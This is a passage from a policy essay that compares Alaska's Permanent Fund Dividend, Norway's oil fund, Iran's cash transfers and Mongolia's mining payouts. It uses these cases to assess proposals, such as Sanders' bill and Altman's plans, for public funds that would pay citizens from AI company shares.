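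### The 2016 veto and the court ruling

Alaska broke with the formula before the 2018 law. Oil prices fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016, and the state's budget depended heavily on oil revenue. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion the legislature had approved for dividends, leaving $696 million. Each recipient got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

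The fund could have paid the full amount, since its earnings reserve held $8.6 billion at the end of that month. Walker cut the dividend because the rest of the government was short of money.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. The constitution sends the fund's income to the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should move without a yearly vote. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The constitution generally forbids earmarking state revenue in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment exempted putting royalties into the fund, but not spending its income. Dividends therefore need an appropriation each year, which the governor can veto. News From The States reports that legislators have typically reduced the dividend since then to balance the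 budget and avoid drawing on savings.

Unlike the holders of Argentina's GDP-linked securities, Alaskans had a statute but no contract. The formula still produces a dividend amount every year, which politicians argue over, but the state doesn't owe it to anyone.

Broad support for the dividend did not protect the formula either. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on government. But the state had abolished its income tax in 1980 and had few other sources of revenue, so its need for money put pressure on the formula.

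### The yearly contest

In 2026 the governor proposed paying the full formula amount, which was forecast at about $3,650, while the legislature's draft set the dividend at zero. Sabbatini (2026) wrote at the time that both figures were far from what residents would get. The House approved $1,500 and the Senate $1,000. A committee of six legislators settled on the final $1,200, according to the Juneau Independent.

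Each $100 added to the dividend costs the state about $67 million. The full formula payment would have cost about $2.4 billion, almost as much as the state spent on its education and health departments together in the previous budget. Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put education at $1.4 billion and health at $1.1 billion. *A Frank Budget Conversation* (Painter, 2026), a presentation by the director of the legislature's finance office, showed a deficit of about $1.5 billion in the governor's budget. Covering it would have cut the state's main budget reserve from $3.0 billion to $1.6 billion in a single year.

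The same thing happened in 2023, when Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a full dividend and signed a budget that funded about a third of it. According to the Juneau Empire's *This year's PFD is a budget-balancing $1,304*, House leaders had also pushed for about $2,700. Half of that year's withdrawal would have paid roughly that amount. Fixing the dividend at half of each withdrawal would at least make the two laws consistent, because the dividend could never take more than half of the money available. But the split would still be an ordinary statute that the legislature could ignore.

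Elections also seem to affect the payment. In the table above, it is higher in 2022, 2024 and 2026, when Alaskans elected their legislators, than in the years just before and after. Three elections are too few to rule out coincidence, and energy costs and oil prices explain part of the pattern.

The extra $200 in 2026 came from oil. Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, reports that the Iran war had raised oil prices far above the forecast, which gave the state more to spend. The fund's income no longer depends on Alaskan oil, but the size of the check partly does, because the dividend competes for money with services that oil helps to fund. Low oil prices led to a cut in the dividend in 2016. An AI dividend could have the same problem. If AI reduced wage tax revenue, a legislature would be tempted to fill the gap from the dividend fund just when people most needed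 the payments.

Sabbatini also notes that the 2025 payment was the lowest since 1982 after adjusting for inflation. The first check, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth more than $3,300 today.

### Who pays when the dividend shrinks

Cutting an equal payment works like a tax of the same dollar amount on every recipient. In 2026 the dividend was about $2,700 a person below the formula amount, or nearly $11,000 for a family of four. That is 22 percent of income for a family that earns $50,000 and 2 percent for one that earns $500,000. Workers who fly in from other states lose nothing, because they never received a dividend.

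Keithley (2026), a campaigner for larger dividends, argues in the column *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that the dividend gives ordinary families property income, which elsewhere goes mostly to the rich. In 2024 the highest-earning fifth of US households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income, and the middle fifth about $1,300. A full formula dividend would give a family of four more than the top fifth's average. The counterargument is that poorer families also rely most on public schools and health programs, so the effect of cutting the dividend depends on what the state does with the money. A progressive income tax could fund both the dividend and these services, but Alaska's legislature has not adopted one.

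*Short-Run Economic Impacts of Alaska Fiscal Options* (Knapp, Berman and Guettabi, 2016) compared ways of closing the state's deficit and estimated that a $1,000 cut in the dividend would push 12,000 to 15,000 people below the poverty line. *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (Berman, 2018) recalculated household incomes with and without the dividend, because census surveys miss much of it, particularly what children receive. Without the dividend, up to 25 percent more Indigenous Alaskans would have fallen below the poverty line. The effect was larger for older people than for children, and it had weakened over time. These calculations assume that people would have earned the same income without the dividend, so they are less accurate if the dividend changes how much people work.

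### Did people work less?

The main study of the dividend's effect on employment is *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). Because every Alaskan receives the dividend, Jones and Marinescu could not compare recipients with non-recipients within the state. Instead, they built a "synthetic Alaska", an average of other states weighted to resemble Alaska before the dividend began. They compared employment in the two from 1982 to 2014, using the national survey from which the US unemployment rate is calculated.

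The share of Alaskans with jobs did not fall relative to the synthetic state, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17 percent. To check whether such gaps could arise by chance, the study repeated the comparison for other states as if they had introduced a dividend.

Earlier research suggests that people who receive money work a little less, yet employment in Alaska held up. One proposed explanation is that residents spend the dividend in local shops, restaurants and clinics, which then hire more staff. In line with this, employment did better in industries that sell locally than in those that compete with producers elsewhere. If this explanation is right, a trial that pays a few hundred people would overstate the loss of work, because it is too small to raise local demand.

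The result has limits. The survey data cover only a few years before 1982 for matching Alaska with its synthetic counterpart, and those years included the aftermath of building the pipeline. Oil also brought the state a great deal of other money in the 1980s. The dividend was unusual, too, because oil companies and investments paid for it, so residents faced no new tax that might have discouraged work.

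### How people spent the money

Chang-Tai Hsieh (2003), in *Do Consumers React to Anticipated Income Changes?*, found that Alaskan households spread their spending over the year, as economists expect of people who know that money is coming. Their spending did not visibly jump when the annual dividend arrived, although the same households spent more when they received tax refunds.

Lorenz Kueng (2018) reached a different result in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, using transaction records from a personal finance website. Within three months, people spent about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on services and everyday goods. The richest spent more than 50 cents, even though they had plenty of savings. Kueng argues that poor planning does them little harm because the dividend is a tiny part of their income. Users of a finance website may not be typical, but the records are far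 more detailed than the household survey Hsieh used.

*Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020) studied police incidents around the payment date. Incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose by 14 percent the day after the payment and by 10 percent over the next four weeks. Property crime fell by 8 percent, and violent crime did not change. The changes were small over a year, and the estimated cost of the additional crime was a very small share of the money paid out. Monthly payments might avoid the spike and would be more useful for rent.

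All of this evidence comes from modest payments. Over the decades that Jones and Marinescu studied, the dividend was usually between a few hundred and about two thousand dollars a year. That is enough to lift some families over the poverty line, but few people could have quit a job because of it. Alaska's record doesn't show how people would respond to a payment of 10 percent of US output, which would be about $9,000 a year for each person, or $36,000 for a family of four.

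## What do the schemes of Norway, Iran and Mongolia add?

Norway owns an oil fund about 25 times as large as Alaska's but pays its citizens no dividend from it. Iran paid cash to nearly everyone, and the payments were much larger than Alaska's relative to what people earned. Mongolia promised its citizens a share of mining income before most of that income had arrived.

### How Norway taxes and saves its oil income

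Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary corporate tax of 22 percent, then a special tax of 71.8 percent on what remains, so the state gets 78 percent of their profit. The state also owns parts of many oil fields and about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. The 2026 budget expected NOK 302.5 billion from petroleum taxes and NOK 254.9 billion from other petroleum income, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. After the Iran war pushed up energy prices, the government raised its forecast of total petroleum income by about 30 percent to NOK 721.1 billion and said it would save the windfall, according to OE Digital's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026).

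The special tax works like the cash-flow tax described earlier, and since 2022 it has included refunds on losses. These refunds are easier to manage in one industry with a few dozen companies than across a whole economy.

Norway pays its net petroleum income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. Parliament then transfers back enough to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. In the 2026 budget, the government planned to pay in NOK 521.3 billion and take out NOK 452.2 billion.

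### The spending rule

Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a guideline to spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. The finance ministry first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered its estimate to 3 percent from the 2018 budget. If the estimate is right, the state can follow this guideline indefinitely without reducing the fund's purchasing power.

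The ministry aims for 2.7 percent in normal years. It expects to go above 3 percent in recessions and after market crashes, as it did during the pandemic in 2020, and estimates that the average will then be near 3 percent.

| Fund spending in the 2026 budget documents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOK billion | 410 | 534 | 579 |
| Share of the fund | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Share of output outside oil and shipping | 10.2% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
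| Share of government spending | 21.5% | 25.8% | 26.8% |

By May 2026, estimated spending from the fund for that year was down to 2.7 percent of its value (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026*, 2026). For 2027 the government proposed to spend NOK 608.4 billion, also 2.7 percent (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). A November deal in parliament added NOK 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026), bringing the total to about 2.8 percent of the fund's value at the end of September.

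No law forces Norwegian governments to follow the guideline, and they overspent in several early years. Recently they have kept to it closely, while Alaska's legislature has ignored a formula that is still law. One reason is probably that Norway's rule limits total spending from the fund and lets parliament decide how to divide it, whereas Alaska's formula reserves money for one purpose. Another is that the rule has been easy to follow. Spending from the fund rose by a third after inflation between 2024 and 2026 because the fund had grown so fast, and about 80 percent of its growth since the start of 2024 came from investment returns. Governments have not yet had to follow the rule through a long decline in the fund while relying on it for more than a quarter of the budget.

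The rule also applies to an estimate of fund spending, not to the cash that parliament withdraws. The ministry's estimate leaves out temporary swings in taxes and unemployment benefits, so a recession doesn't force immediate cuts. The estimate for 2026 was NOK 579 billion, while the planned withdrawal was NOK 452 billion. The two differed mainly because a change in payment dates had brought forward some tax revenue.

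If AI reduced wages, Norwegian officials would have to decide whether the lost tax revenue was temporary. Taxes from the economy outside oil were due to raise NOK 1,560 billion in 2026. If they fell permanently by a tenth, spending from the fund would rise to NOK 735 billion, or 3.6 percent of its value. The fund would have to grow by about 27 percent to bring the share back to 2.8 percent. Such growth is plausible if AI also raised share prices, since the shares the fund owns returned more than 70 percent over the past three years.

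### Why Norwegians get no dividend

Norway's 2027 amount would give each resident about NOK 110,000, or nearly $12,000, if divided equally. That is ten times what Alaskans received in 2026 and more than 10 percent of US output per person. Norwegians instead receive the money as health care, schools, pensions and lower taxes.

The risk of inflation explains why Norway's government limits total spending, but not, as is usually argued, why it pays no dividend. Norway has few people and little unemployment, so a large increase in spending would push up prices and interest rates and draw workers away from export industries. But public spending of the same size as a dividend would also add to demand.

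Whether Norway's fund pays for public services or a dividend is a political choice. By law, money can leave the fund only through the state budget and with parliament's approval, so a dividend would have to compete with hospitals and defense every year. This keeps the budget coherent, but no citizen has a personal claim on the fund. If AI cut wages in Norway, the fund could replace the lost tax revenue without any of the money reaching the people whose wages fell.

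### What an AI crash would do to the fund

Norway's oil fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion, about $2.4 trillion, on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies and aims to keep 70 percent of its money in shares. Because its benchmark index weights companies largely by market value, AI companies make up more of its portfolio whenever they outperform the rest of the market, without anyone deciding to buy more shares.

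That also concentrates the risk. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, warns in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) that many of the largest companies now depend on the same things, including returns on AI infrastructure and access to advanced chips. In Digi.no's *Tangen*, the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, says that one thing could now torpedo much of the portfolio, whereas each company used to have its own problems.

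*Stress testing*, by the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, uses the portfolio at the end of 2025 to estimate what would happen if AI spending failed to raise productivity and investors lost faith.

| | Value, NOK bn | Change | Change, NOK bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and infrastructure | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund, including cash | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

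Bonds gain because the scenario assumes that central banks cut interest rates. A year earlier, a similar test put the loss at 18 percent of the fund. The managers choose extreme, unlikely events, so 35 percent is not a forecast.

A loss of that size from the fund's September 2026 value would leave about NOK 14,300 billion. The planned spending for 2027 would then be 4.3 percent of the fund. Returning to 3 percent at once would require about NOK 187 billion a year in spending cuts or other revenue, nearly 9 percent of the 2026 budget outside petroleum. Under the guideline, governments should adjust over several years. If they closed the gap in five equal steps, they would spend about NOK 560 billion more than the rule allows, or 4 percent of the remaining fund. Norway could afford that if markets then returned to normal.

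Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* reports Tangen's warning that in a crash, transfers from Norway's fund and tax revenue could fall together while the cost of unemployment benefits rose. This weakens the idea that a fund insures citizens against AI. If AI disappoints, workers should in theory keep their share of income and need the fund less. But a crash on this scale would probably also cause a recession, and people would lose income from both work and the fund.

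Falling prices have already reduced the value of Norway's fund. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) put the loss at more than $160 billion, or 8 percent, in just over four months, mainly on American companies.

Norges Bank advises against capping the holdings of Norway's fund in any sector or company. AI now affects share prices well outside the technology sector, and a cap on a single company would stop working if the company split in two. A tighter cap would also have lowered returns since 1994. For a fund meant to follow AI-generated value, limited access to unlisted companies is a larger problem. Norway's fund can buy them only in narrow cases, so it has shared in OpenAI's rise mostly through listed owners such as Microsoft.

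### Iran's cash in place of cheap fuel

Iran used to give its people a share of the country's oil by selling them fuel far below the world price. Richer households gained most because they drove more and heated larger homes. In December 2010 the government steeply raised the prices of energy and bread, and the rationed price of gasoline quadrupled. To compensate, the government paid 455,000 rials a month per person into family bank accounts.

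Iran's cash transfers covered more than 70 million people and equaled 28 percent of median household income per person (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018, *Cash transfers and labor supply*). For a family with half the median income, they added 56 percent. The program cost roughly 6 percent of GDP, so it is much closer than Alaska's dividend to the large payments proposed for AI.

Iran's payment had no indexing rule. Consumer prices rose by about 20, 30 and 35 percent in the next three years, as sanctions tightened and the currency collapsed, so the payment lost more than half its purchasing power. It stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade, and by the time the government introduced larger payments for most households in 2022, prices had risen roughly tenfold.

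The funding was fixed in rials as well. The government raised fuel prices only occasionally, so inflation made fuel cheap again and the subsidy returned. A payment tied to the value of the fuel sold at world prices would have kept up with inflation, but households would also have had to accept regular fuel price increases. From the start, the payments cost more than the price rises brought in, and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover part of the gap. This borrowing probably added to the inflation that eroded the payments.

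### Did Iranians work less?

Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei followed the same households before and after the payments began. Everyone received the same amount, so the payment was much larger relative to the previous year's income for some households than for others. The researchers compared changes in work between these two groups, and between families that started receiving the money at different times.

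Phenomenal World's *Compensation Treatment* reports that Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no fall in working hours or labor force participation, and found that women and self-employed men worked more. In an earlier version of the study, they did find that young people with weak ties to the labor market worked less. People in service jobs worked longer, perhaps because some used the money to expand a business.

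The comparison depends on poorer and richer families otherwise following similar trends. That is uncertain because fuel prices jumped for everyone that year, and poor families may have had to work more to pay their bills. The payment also lost value so quickly that few people could have planned to live on it.

The program's funding was also unusual. The International Growth Centre's *Do cash transfers make poor work less* notes that raising energy prices arguably made the economy more efficient, whereas most taxes that could fund a UBI discourage work. A levy on AI would have this advantage only where companies overuse AI because governments subsidize it or tax labor more heavily.

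*Cash Transfers, Food Consumption, and Nutrition of the Poor in Iran* (Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour, 2020) studies how poor families spent Iran's cash transfers. The abstract of related work by Mostafavi-Dehzooei and colleagues reports that the transfers raised the share of food in poor households' spending and their intake of foods rich in protein and vitamins. The World Bank estimated that the share of Iranians living on less than $5.50 a day fell from about 13 percent in 2009 to 8 percent in 2013. The share rose again in 2014, and the Bank named the falling real value of the payments as a likely cause.

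### Mongolia's promises

In Mongolia, payments began as competing election promises. Before the 2004 election, one party promised MNT 10,000 a month for every child, and its main rival offered MNT 500,000 to newlyweds and newborns. The budget could not cover either promise. The coalition that followed paid MNT 3,000 a month, at first only to poor families with at least three children, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*.

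Metal prices then rose, and in 2006 the government introduced a windfall profits tax on mining. The money went into a fund that added MNT 100,000 a year per child. This worked as long as prices stayed high. In the 2008 campaign, one of the same two parties promised every citizen MNT 1 million and the other promised MNT 1.5 million.

The global financial crisis delayed the payments, and Mongolia's parliament voted to repeal the windfall tax from 2011. The government set up the Human Development Fund anyway. In 2010 it paid every citizen MNT 120,000, which in total cost three times as much as the previous year's child payments, according to the ILO's *Financing social protection through taxation of natural resources* (2016). The payment then rose to MNT 21,000 a month. In 2012, an election year, older people also received a single payment of MNT 1 million.

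In 2012 the fund spent the equivalent of 18 percent of all government revenue, about twice what it collected from mining, and borrowed to cover the gap. In *Resources to cash* (2015), Yeung and Howes attribute the failure to basing payments on election promises instead of mining revenue. Paying citizens a share of that revenue would have kept the fund out of debt but given them roughly half as much.

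After the 2012 election, Mongolia's government ended the universal payments and went back to paying only for children. When it closed the fund in 2016, it passed debts of MNT 1.071 trillion, equal to about 17 months of the universal payments, to a new savings fund. The new fund took until 2019 to clear the debts and begin saving.

Yeung and Howes find that Mongolia's transfers significantly reduced poverty and inequality while they lasted. But people came to see them as wasteful and irresponsible. In opinion polls, the share of Mongolians who wanted to distribute mining wealth directly fell from a peak of 25 percent to under 10 percent. In 2019 parliament banned parties from promising voters cash or shares from mining revenue.

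An AI dividend would invite the same mistake, because a candidate could easily promise voters a share of profits that exist only in forecasts.

### Shares that people could give up

Mongolia also tried something close to universal basic capital. In 2011 the government gave each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company with a huge coal deposit. The company had debts, partly because the government had used it to fund the cash payments, and it paid no dividend for years.

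Mongolian citizens could sell their shares only to the state, which repeatedly offered to take them back. Older people gave up theirs for the MNT 1 million they received in 2012. Students could exchange half of theirs for tuition fees. Before the 2016 election, anyone could swap a third for about MNT 300,000 in cash. By 2020, when a full holding earned a dividend of MNT 96,480, or $34, only about a third of Mongolians still had all their shares.

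A ban on private sales, the safeguard that Growiec and colleagues want for basic capital, did not protect these holdings, because the government itself bought the shares and its offers helped it win votes. Still, the shares, unlike the earlier cash payments, led people to organize and demand open meetings, dividends and information about the company's performance, although the state owned almost 85 percent of the company and still made the decisions.

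### How AI income differs from oil income

Norway claimed the seabed for the state in 1963, six years before the discovery of its first major oil field. Companies needed the state's permission to drill. In 1975, after the oil price had quadrupled, Norway added the special tax to fields that companies were already developing. The companies complained but stayed, because they could not move the oil elsewhere.

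An AI developer builds its model with private money and owns it. A government could tax the profit at 78 percent, but the company could assign the model to a subsidiary in another country, as multinationals did with patents they moved to Ireland. A state that wants ownership has to buy shares, tax companies or negotiate for a stake.

Data centers are harder to move once companies have built them, but a state can still charge only what its location is worth. If a site with cheap power saves a company $50 million a year compared with the next best site abroad, a government that charges more than $50 million a year will lose the next data center, even if each one earns billions. An oil state can take most of a field's pure profit because companies can't extract the same oil anywhere else. Customers are harder to move than servers, so a levy on sales to residents is closer to an oil tax than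 a levy on the companies' profits is.

Oil also runs out, which is why Norway saves its oil revenue. AI income has no natural end, so a government has less reason to save it for future generations. But competition could eliminate the pure profit of today's AI companies within a few years, and a government that treated that profit as permanent would repeat Mongolia's error.

The largest difference is in the rest of the budget. Oil production employs few people, and Norway's oil money comes on top of the taxes everyone else pays, whereas AI income would partly replace wages. In outcome A of the invented economy, where a few AI companies keep the gains, a government that taxes wages at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent sees its revenue rise from 29 to 46 while output doubles. If the cost of public services doubled too, the government would need 58, so it would be 12 short even without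 paying a dividend.

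## How would a public fund that owns AI shares pay citizens?

A state can own shares in the companies that build and run AI models, though no state owns the models as Norway owns its seabed. A share is a claim on part of whatever a company pays its owners in the future. If a public fund held many of these shares and paid citizens a fixed percentage of their value each year, the payments would rise and fall with what investors expect AI companies to earn.

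### Why share prices follow expected profit

In theory, a company is worth the sum of all the payments that its owners expect from it, with later payments counting for less:

value today = payment in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + payment in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …

Suppose investors expect an AI developer to pay its owners nothing for nine years and $100 billion a year from the tenth year on. If they require a yearly return of 10 percent, the company is worth $424 billion now. A profit tax might raise nothing for nine years, but a fund that owned half of the company would already own a stake worth $212 billion. If investors then halved their forecast of the payments, the stake would lose half its value the same day.

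The fund's stake grows with the company, so no legislature has to levy a tax each year. Deductions that reduce a company's taxable profit don't reduce the value of its shares, and usually raise it by saving the company money. Moving patents to an Irish subsidiary doesn't reduce the fund's stake either, because the fund owns part of the whole group.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to profit. A company that will pay its owners $10 billion next year, and 6 percent more each year after that, is worth $250 billion if investors require a return of 10 percent. If they start to require 11 percent, its value falls to $200 billion, even though its expected profits have not changed.

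How much a fund gains depends on how it gets its shares. Market prices already include the profits that investors expect, so a fund that buys shares earns only a normal return unless AI does better than expected. A fund that receives shares free gains their whole value, at the expense of the existing owners. Those owners are mostly rich. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the top tenth own 93 percent of all US equities.

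### Altman's yearly levy in shares

In 2021, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay all adults equal amounts of cash and shares each year. Companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land in dollars. People could not sell future distributions or borrow against them.

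Altman's estimate started from $50 trillion in US companies and $30 trillion in private land. He assumed that both would double in value in a decade, but that the tax would lower the total by 15 percent, to $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. The full rate would apply only once GDP had grown by 50 percent from the time the law passed.

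The levy would cover all large companies, so it would also capture gains that banks or retailers made by using AI. But companies would owe it every year, whether or not they did well. An investor who would otherwise have earned 8 percent a year would earn about 5.4 percent. After about 28 years, a company would have handed over half of its shares.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed in June 2026 to take half at once. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, would tax companies that earn more than $200 million a year from any of these activities:

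- running AI data centers
- making chips and other computing equipment for AI
- developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust as training became more efficient
- developing or making advanced robots

A company would pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a billion shares, each worth $1,000. It issues another billion and gives them to the Treasury. The company is still worth $1 trillion and has paid no cash, but each share is now worth $500, so the original owners have lost half the value of their stake. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, for example, would shrink from about 26 percent to about 13 percent.

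Because the Act covers chipmakers as well as AI developers, the fund's income would not depend on which of them kept the gains. In the invented economy described earlier, suppose the fund owned half of all compute income and pure profit, and that both came entirely from companies the Act covers. It would receive 55 out of an output of 200 whether a few developers kept their prices high or the gains went to the owners of scarce hardware. If competition cut prices across the economy instead, it would receive 23 out of 120. In every case, the fund would receive no income from ordinary machines and buildings.

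The Act would give companies that mix AI with other business 90 days to separate the two, though large break-ups usually take far longer. The state would take half of the AI business and none of the rest. Read literally, the separation rule would also stop Microsoft from owning part of OpenAI, because an AI company's owners could not engage in any other business.

A seven-person commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists provided by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and put representatives on company boards. The Act would allow those representatives to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment, even at the expense of profit.

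### Seven trillion dollars and $1,000 a person

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a 5 percent dividend could start at more than $1,000 a person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people, which is consistent with the estimate. That is a little over 1 percent of output per person, and nearly as much as each person would get if the government divided all its corporate income tax revenue equally among residents.

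The $7 trillion figure is less certain. It requires the covered businesses to be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, and SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed. Much of the total must therefore come from chipmakers and the AI divisions of large technology companies. Those divisions have no share price until the companies separate them. If state control and forced break-ups lowered the value of the businesses by a fifth, the payment would fall to about $824.

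A fund that spent 5 percent of its value each year would need to be worth about $61 trillion to pay everyone 10 percent of output per person, or about $9,000 a year. For the fund to reach that size, the AI companies would have to become almost nine times as valuable if the rest of the economy did not grow, and even more valuable if it did.

The senator's office also states that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government could not lose money on the shares in the sense that it would have paid nothing for them. But the fund would take half of any fall in value, and this would hurt citizens who had come to rely on its payments.

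### Permission to spend, but little cash

The Act would allow payments to citizens but not require them. Under the Act, 5 percent of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated" each year. In US budget law, Congress must still pass a separate appropriation before authorized money can be spent. Congress could spend nothing, or spend the whole sum on health care, education and housing, which the Act lists alongside direct payments. The Act sets no minimum for those payments, so citizens would have no more claim to the money than Alaskans have to their dividend.

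Another provision limits the cash available by barring any payout that would "require the sale" of the fund's shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and conceded that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. To give the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because half would go to their private owners. That is more than twice NVIDIA's annual operating profit at its latest quarterly rate, and OpenAI and Anthropic have little or nothing to distribute.

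If the companies paid dividends of 1.2 percent of their value, a typical rate for large US companies in recent years, the fund would receive $84 billion, or $247 a person. The state could use its votes to press for higher dividends, but a company that loses money would have to borrow to pay them.

Companies could also reward private shareholders without paying the fund any cash, by buying back shares. Suppose the fund and private investors each own 100 shares, and the company buys 20 from the private investors for cash. The fund's stake rises from 50 to about 56 percent, which compensates it for the cash it didn't receive, but citizens receive nothing that year.

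Allowing the fund to sell shares would solve the cash problem but shrink the state's stake. If the fund received 1.2 percent of its value in dividends and sold 3.8 percent of its shares each year, the state's 50 percent stake would fall to about 34 percent after ten years and 23 percent after twenty. The yearly payment would still grow in dollars if the companies' value rose by more than 4 percent a year. Roll Call describes the fund as unable to sell at all, although the wording bars only payouts that would require a sale.

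### What the autumn 2026 fall would have done

Chip companies' shares lost about a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The table shows what a fall of that size would do to the $7 trillion fund. Its last row instead uses the 53 percent fall in share prices from the Norwegian fund's stress test of an AI crash.

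| Value of the fund | 5 percent of it, per person | Dividends of $84 billion, per person |
|---|---|---|
| $7.0 trillion | $1,029 | $247 |
| $5.25 trillion (down 25%) | $772 | $247 |
| $3.3 trillion (down 53%) | $484 | $247 |

The dividend column assumes that companies don't change their payouts, which is plausible for a few months but not in a long slump. The column shows a conflict within the Act, because the spending limit follows share prices, and so expected future profit, while the cash follows the profit that companies have already decided to distribute. If developers reinvested all their profit during a boom, the limit would rise sharply while the payments stayed small. The ban on forced sales thus removes the main advantage of using share prices as an indicator.

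If the fund could sell shares, the payment would follow prices closely, because the Act averages the fund's month-end values over a single year. If the fund were about 12 percent below its starting value at the end of October, the first month of the US fiscal year, and 25 percent below it from the end of November on, its average for the year would be about $5.3 trillion. The payment would drop from $1,029 to about $783 in the first year. A five-year average like Alaska's would have spread the drop over several years.

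Another practical problem with the formula is that it uses the average value for the year in which Congress spends the money, and nobody knows that figure until the year is over. A Congress that promised $1,000 a person in October could find the following September that the law allowed only $783. Using the previous year's average would avoid this.

### Small stakes and the president's interest

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Gardels reports that the fund could invest in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and distribute its returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves it to policymakers and companies to decide where the fund's initial money would come from, and describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

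Altman later discussed a more specific plan, under which every leading US developer would contribute 5 percent of its shares to a fund modeled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion. If OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic all took part, at valuations of $852 billion, $1.77 trillion and $1.4 trillion, the fund would hold about $200 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $30.

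In June, President Trump told reporters that a possible public stake would "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The article also reports that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Even if a 5 percent stake in the three companies grew tenfold, it would pay only about $300 a person each year. Axios describes AI as broadly unpopular in the United States and reports that some industry leaders think sharing the wealth would improve its image.

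The US government already owns 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares rose nearly 400 percent in less than a year, but no rule requires it to pay citizens any of the gain. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government acquired the stake under an existing law that subsidizes chipmaking, whereas a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress.

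A government that was not given shares would have to buy them. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that economists on the left and right object that the United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow the money. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5 percent and the shares returned an average of 7 percent a year, it would gain an average of $25 billion a year, or about $74 a person. If the shares fell by a quarter, it would lose $250 billion and still owe $45 billion in interest.

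Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the British parliament, has argued for a British sovereign wealth fund to spread the ownership of capital more widely. Britain has no AI developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, so its fund would mostly have to buy foreign shares, as Norway's does. The fund could still protect British people against losing out to foreign AI companies, but it would have to pay the market price for the shares.

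### Accounts that belong to individuals

A state can put shares in citizens' own accounts instead of owning them itself. Trump Accounts, which opened on July 4, 2026, are tax-deferred investment accounts for American children. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each baby born from 2025 to 2028, and companies and individuals can add more, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*.

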